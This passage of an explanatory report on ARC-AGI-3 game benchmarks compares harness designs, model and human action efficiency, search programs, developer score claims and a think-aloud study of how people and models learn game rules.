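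*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) supports the view that the Standard harness made Astra lose things it had learned. The study recorded when players first recognised each rule of a game and whether they later departed from it, and it included 25 Astra runs on the public games in each condition. With the Standard harness, Astra departed from 55 of the 221 rules it had recognised (25 per cent) and finished 12 of the 25 games. With the adapter, it departed from 4 of 132 (3 per cent) and finished all 25. The figures for departures are only suggestive, because the adapter runs contain much less visible reasoning to examine.

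The bottom row of the table is harder to explain. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra should have had little or no private reasoning for the adapter to preserve, yet its score still rose from 35.2 to 96.7 per cent. Much of that gain probably came from keeping the conversation, including the observations and Astra's visible replies. With the Standard harness, "none" also scored higher than "low", possibly because Astra reasoned more in its visible replies when it could not reason privately, so more of its reasoning carried over to the next move.

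ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that a generally intelligent system should be able to decide for itself what to write down. That is reasonable to test, and a shared minimal set-up is better for comparing companies. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because people remember what they were thinking on the previous move.

Neither condition shows what next-token prediction can do alone. OpenAI trained Astra to reason before it acts, and switching off the reasoning for a test does not undo that training. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that, as of March 2026, models answering without extended reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest and easiest of the three tests. Most of these models have also had some post-training, so their results don't isolate next-token prediction either. But their poor performance suggests that Astra's ability owes a good deal to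 what developers added after pre-training.

### Fewer actions than people

With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected that models, even once they could finish the games, would need many more actions than people. It observes that once a leading model understands how a game works, the model generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

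Astra recorded positions, rules and plans in its notes, using a compact shorthand of its own. One plan for moving coloured parts read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stood for colours. Other models had done something similar, but ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise.

People could have finished the games in fewer actions than the human baseline suggests. Testers earned their bonus for finishing games, so they had no financial reason to save moves. A person may also press a button just to see what it does, while a model can spend thousands of tokens predicting the result. Astra therefore learned more from each action than most people did, but it cost much more to run. At maximum effort, the adapter run cost about $315 per game, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

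### Search programs written by people and by models

A system can also make progress in these games without a language model. Rudakov and colleagues built a program that explores each level as a map, where every distinct picture of the board is a point and every action is a link from one point to another.

1. It divides the board into single-coloured regions and ranks them by how much they look like buttons. In games with clicking, this replaces 4,096 possible clicks with a short list.
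2. If the current picture has promising actions that it has not tried, it picks one at random and records the result.
3. If not, it takes the shortest known route to a picture that does.
4. When no promising actions remain anywhere within reach, it moves on to less promising ones.

On six games from an early preview of ARC-AGI-3, the program completed a median of 30 of the 52 levels in eight-hour runs. In a shorter comparison on three private games, with up to 4,000 actions per game, an agent built on GPT-4.1 completed 5 levels, while a program that acted at random completed 6. Systematic record-keeping evidently helped more than that model's reasoning about the games.

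But the program never builds a model of how the game works, so it can't work out what a key is for, and it starts each level almost from scratch. It works only if the same action always has the same result and nothing on the board is hidden. It made little progress in ls20 after the second level because there were too many possible pictures to visit. The preview counted completed levels and used the number of actions only to break ties. Under the March scoring rule, a program that tries nearly everything would score very low and would usually be stopped before it finished a level.

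Other harnesses let the language model write its own programs. One from Duke University let Claude Opus 4.6 use Python to look back through its past moves. This raised the model's score from 0.0 to 97.1 per cent in a variant of one game, but its score in another game stayed at 0.0. The researchers had access to only three public games when they built the harness, and ARC Prize took the uneven results as evidence that such harnesses do not carry over well to new games. The 97.1 per cent score also shows that Opus 4.6 could read the board well enough to play, so the text format did not cause its zero without the harness.

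Astra used code more generally. In PRO-LONG, a harness that let it run programs, it built a new set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another for guards that moved. A further program compared its predictions with what happened on the board. The coding agents that wrote Python generators for Brainfuck had done much the same thing. In both cases the model worked out what was needed and wrote the search program itself, whereas Rudakov's team had to supply theirs.

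More elaborate harnesses do not always help. A small open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, won the first stage of ARC Prize's 2026 competition by writing and running Python. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) reports that hand-designed tools made it perform worse, and that most of its gains came from better base models and from seeing the board as an image. The third-placed team built a procedure that proposed several actions and chose between them, but scored best with it switched off.

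Since Astra's release, others have reported near-perfect scores with Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.16 per cent without tools. Nvidia built a harness that let Opus clear every level, according to TNW. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* claims almost the same result with basic tools for searching files and running scripts. Strands' harness saved each board to a file, and Opus could search that record or write a program to analyse it before choosing its next moves. These are developers' reports about their own products. Which games they used also matters a great deal, because the public games are easier and their solutions are available. ARC Prize itself released a program that scores 100 per cent on the public games by replaying human moves.

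Even so, the reports fit OpenAI's finding from July that a model's score with the minimal harness greatly understated what the same weights could do with a usable record of the game.

### People thinking aloud

Scores and action counts do not show whether people and models learn a game in the same way. In an October 2026 study, Liu and colleagues asked people to say what they were thinking as they played the 25 public games. The study covers 144 complete playthroughs by 64 people recruited online. The team compared these with 250 published records of models playing the same games, 100 with minimal harnesses and 150 with more elaborate ones.

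People were more likely than models to describe a rule roughly. One player said that an enemy was following her path and planned to lead it on a detour, without working out how far behind it was. A model playing the same game listed the exact rows an enemy visited and noted that it returned every eight moves. Rough descriptions appeared in 72 of the 144 human games (50.0 per cent) and in 17 of the 119 successful games by models with three of the harnesses (14.3 per cent). The human pattern fits the study of 121 new board games, where a crude simulation matched people's judgements better than an expert one.

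Part of this difference may come from how the two groups reported their thoughts. People talked while looking at a picture, and speakers rarely give coordinates, so they might have known the enemy's position more precisely than they said. Most of the models received the board as numbers, and many had to write notes or code that needed exact values.

The team also classified why players acted. Among actions meant to gather information, people and models tested a specific hypothesis about equally often (49.2 and 49.0 per cent of cases). People more often tried something just to see what would happen (40.6 per cent, against 10.7 per cent for models). But the researchers put another 35.5 per cent of the models' cases in a mixed category, compared with only 0.1 per cent of the human cases. If most of those mixed cases included some of this open exploration, the gap would largely disappear.

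People and models both compared the new games to ones they knew, people in 26 per cent of games and models in 22 per cent. One person took an object for a teleport pipe from Mario and then dropped the idea, and one model compared a game to peg solitaire. Both groups also sometimes worked out a rule before they had seen it in action. Models with elaborate harnesses did this more often than people. Those with visible reasoning did it for 7 to 11 per cent of rules, compared with 4 per cent for people.

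The study recorded 15 cases where a person firmly accepted a false rule and 593 where a model did, and each group later corrected about three quarters of its cases. Models write down far more of what they believe, so their higher count does not show that they were wrong more often. Their correction rate suggests that the newer systems often abandon a wrong theory, which Opus 4.7 had failed to do in ka59.

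The study selected its human games for success, leaving out everyone who gave up, ran out of time or failed a practice game, so it cannot show how often people in general recover from confusion. Most of the model games in the main comparison were also successes, and the systems differed in their budgets and in how much of their reasoning was public. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did much of the labelling, including for games it had played. The researchers checked samples of the labels and found that 97 of 100 correctly identified when a player recognised a rule, and 30 of 30 correctly identified why a player acted. Those samples are small, and the researchers used the same categories as the model when checking them.

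### What these games leave out

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. The games are deterministic, so one careful test of a button shows what it does in that situation. If effects were random or delayed, a player would have to repeat tests and weigh conflicting results, as in the bandit problems with drifting pay-offs, where models did worse than people. Every game also has a definite goal set by its designer, and the player finds out at once when a level is complete.

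Liu and colleagues suggest making future games harder by breaking familiar expectations, hiding causes that players must infer from many observations, and making boards too complex to model exactly. Players would then have to decide which details to ignore, and the models' precise descriptions might become less of an advantage. They also suggest asking players to build something with many parts, such as a machine that sorts and carries objects, because a player might know how every part works and still have to discover what the parts do together.
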